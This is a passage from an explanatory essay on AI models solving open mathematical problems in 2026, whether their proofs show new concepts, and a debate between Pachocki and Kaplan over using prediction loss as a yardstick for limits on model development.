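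djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen within six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These systems have therefore gone beyond what any person had achieved, and they did so mostly by constructing general proofs.

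The results can't be credited to prediction loss alone, because the models also relied on reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in OpenAI's release took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. Better prediction probably also mattered. OpenAI had been posing open problems to its models for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to a model with a much lower loss. But the essay doesn't compare the models with a weaker pretrained model given the same later training and time to reason, so it remains unknown how much pretraining contributed and how much the later training and reasoning did.

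### Whether the proofs contain new concepts

Proving a theorem nobody could prove is a new ability, but it need not involve a new level of understanding. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* reports that many of the October papers joined ideas from distant fields, drawing on more knowledge than any one person could hold. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes an example from the mathematician Roman Sauer. One of his favourite tricks is to replace a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used this trick to solve two almost unrelated problems, and Sauer called both solutions deeply creative. The model had discovered that a known trick worked on these problems.

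The October release also included a paper proving a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a certain function, the points where it equals 0. The paper ruled out zeros in a quarter of the region where they might have been. Leech and colleagues note that the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with chosen properties, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. They quote one reader who saw little originality in it. The committee that accepted the Yang–Mills proof likewise said that the proof did not properly credit the human work it rests on.

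Other evidence suggests deeper novelty. The model also settled whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a suitable formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and the model's 62-page proof does not need one. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and four papers in the release cite the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. A concept should make further problems easier, and new results are already being used in that way. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes clever new ideas in the papers and expects people to find many further uses for these ideas once they understand them.

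People may take a long time to reach that point. According to GeekWeek, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of code. A useful abstraction can look like disorder to readers who don't yet know it, as one network's method for modular multiplication did. The evidence so far shows new techniques and unexpected connections. None of these reactions identifies a concept as far-reaching as force was for Newton, though two months is very little time to recognise one.

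### The dispute over loss as a yardstick

Pachocki's essay, published in November 2026, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and agree on limits to their development. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the prediction loss in nats, so log-perplexity is the loss. On OpenAI's main test set, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems. The test set is OpenAI's own code, so these losses aren't comparable with those given earlier for ordinary text.

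Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. He argues that loss will fall more slowly near its unknown floor, but that smaller reductions will bring larger leaps in intelligence. This is close to Branwen's thesis that the last bits require the most understanding. In the past figures, large advances accompanied small falls in loss, but this doesn't show that each further fall will bring a larger advance than the last. Pachocki himself notes that writing out a chain of reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering the loss.

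Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison at the centre of the reply. It sets OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

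| Model | Prediction loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are not reasoning models, so the 10-point gap between them fits the view that better prediction makes models more capable. But o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet similarly scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability, not an upper one. A limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked the more capable o3, and could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models.

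The longer record supports Kaplan on this point. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi observes that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of its progress in that period came from later training and longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated during the same period, with the best scores rising 90% faster from April 2024, roughly when developers began to concentrate on reasoning and reinforcement learning. The loss figures have weaknesses, since OpenAI's test set is small and a change in how its models divide text into tokens may have distorted the curve. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief also objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

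Ability rose for years while prediction loss barely moved, so a limit on how far the loss can fall does not limit ability. How far reinforcement learning could improve a single pretrained model is still unknown. The prediction loss of OpenAI's models began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and the company's largest mathematical advances came afterwards. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning achieves more when it starts from a better predictor, but the training after pretraining was changing at the same time.
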